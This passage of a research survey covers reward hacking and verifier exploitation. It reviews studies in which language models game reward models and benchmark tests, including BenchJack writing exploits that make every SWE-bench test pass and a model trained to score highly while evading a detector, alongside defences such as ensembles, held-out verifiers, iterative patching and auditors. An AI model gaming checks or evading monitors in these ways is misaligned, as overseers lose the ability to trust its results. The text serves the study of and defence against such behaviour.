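Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested an averaged ensemble of reward models under reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B gamed 3.8% of coding tasks before this training and 56.9% after training with a single reward model. Using the ensemble instead only reduced the rate to 40.6%, and a defence based on disagreement between reward models reduced it to 36.4%. Beigi and colleagues blame the second defence's remaining failures on biases that the reward models learned from the same data. They didn't test the lowest-score rule, which worked better than averaging for Coste and colleagues.

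Another approach is to ask the verifier an easier question. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that extra votes from one judge soon stopped helping to reject invalid mathematical solutions. Their system, OSVerify, instead has a model propose specific errors, first in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller pieces. A second model call checks whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

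When both methods were set to wrongly reject at most 5% of valid solutions, voting rejected 38% of invalid solutions on 100 competition problems and OSVerify rejected 70%. Under the same limit, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions that experts would have to read by an average of 46% across three sets of problems. It needs many more model calls, plus some solutions of known validity to set the rejection threshold. These tests used fixed solutions, and a search guided by OSVerify could still learn to produce errors that the proposer overlooks.

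### Keeping a verifier for the final choice

A search can also use one verifier to guide it and another to choose among the finalists. The second verifier is useful because the search has not adapted to its errors. In the *SpecBench* case where tree search chose a lookup table over a genuine C compiler, a final check with held-out tests would have reversed the choice.

A final check works only if the finalists include a candidate that doesn't exploit the verifier. In the worst scheduling run that Oved and colleagues describe, one exploit had spread so far that the top 50 programs included nothing better for a final check to select. A shortlist drawn from different branches or stages of the search would be safer.

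A second verifier becomes less independent of the search each time its result guides the search. Suppose the verifier is a set of 300 hidden tests. If the search never sees the results and the tests only choose among ten finalists, luck inflates the winner's score by at most about 6 percentage points on average. If the tests instead decide whether to keep each of 100 successive changes, the search could end with any of up to 2^100 candidates, and the same bound rises to 34 points. That is a worst case, but accept-or-reject decisions can leak information about the tests even if nobody reveals them.

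Some systems use hidden tests during the search. *StarHarness* (2026) evolves the software around a fixed language model. The model that proposes changes receives results from only one set of tasks, and a hidden set decides which changes to keep. Those decisions determine where the next round starts, so the search can gradually adapt to the hidden set too. *StarHarness* keeps a third set for the final evaluation. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) uses the same 300 items to guide the search and choose the winner, and also has a separate test set. That test set can reveal overfitting, but it can't prevent the search from returning an overfitted program.

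### Repairing the verifier between rounds

The obvious remedy for a known flaw is to fix it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a coding agent that automates the search for flaws in benchmarks for AI agents. BenchJack reads a benchmark's code, looks for weaknesses and writes an exploit to get the highest score without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, a nine-line file can make every test report a pass. BenchJack's exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks.

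A second agent then patched the benchmarks, and BenchJack attacked them again. One round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits. But BenchJack found new ones, and the patches reduced the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to basic design choices, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process.

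After three rounds of patches to four better-designed benchmarks, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena and OSWorld. These four had already responded well to the first patch, so three rounds may not be enough for a typical benchmark.

A result of zero means only that this auditor found no exploit with the effort it made. If each new audit had a 50% chance of finding a remaining exploit, one audit would miss it half the time, but five in a row would miss it only about 3% of the time. Repeated audits by the same model can still miss the same flaw, and in these experiments Claude Code did both the attacking and the patching. A test suite can also leave a whole category of inputs unchecked. The supervised C compiler in *SpecBench* passed a standard suite of over 900 programs but accepted many invalid programs, because the suite contained only valid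 ones.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to rubrics, the lists of criteria that a judge uses to score answers. In the paper's example, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks under a rubric whose only criterion is naming the capital of France. In each round, one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric until the answer fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

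The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. Without the instruction to exploit the rubric, accuracy was 72.8%, so much of the gain came from the attacks. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the repaired rubrics also had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. This tests the rubrics against an adaptive method, but better final performance doesn't show how much the models still exploited the rubrics.

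Beigi and colleagues use their attacks to train a detector, which they call an auditor. One model learns to get high scores from a reward model while avoiding detection, and the auditor learns to recognize its exploits from the reward model's internal activations. Later training reduces the reward for any answer the auditor flags. This lowered Llama's rate of gaming coding tasks to 18.4%, compared with 32.3% when they only retrained the reward model on the same attacks. The auditor is itself a learned verifier that stays fixed during this training, so a longer run might find its errors too.

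Adding tests can also help, but not reliably. *RAISE* (2026) adds harder test cases during an evolutionary search and averages the scores over them, because using the worst score made the search less stable. *SpecBench* showed its agents tests that combined several features. This narrowed the gap between visible and held-out results from 35 to 9 points for an SQL database, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed it for several other programs.

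### Asking the model to review its own search

Retrospection keeps the verifier unchanged and prompts the model to check whether the search is exploiting it. An earlier version of the *SpecBench* study tested this in a tree search. At certain steps, the model received the history of code changes and scores and was prompted to judge whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If the answer was yes, later prompts included a warning. The table shows how often the final program improved on the public measure but not on the private one. The ALE-Bench column covers ten programming problems with no exact solution method, such as scheduling and packing.

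| When the model reviewed its search | GPU kernels | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On GPU kernels, reviewing 15% of steps lowered the rate by 17 points, and reviewing each new best score lowered it by 19. Reviewing 10% or 20% of steps did not help, and it is hard to see why 15% would, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Reviewing each new best score is a more natural rule, but on ALE-Bench it had the highest rate, 21 points above no review. That increase is also uncertain because there were only ten problems. The search still rewards the public score, which gives a model little incentive to abandon an exploit it recognizes.
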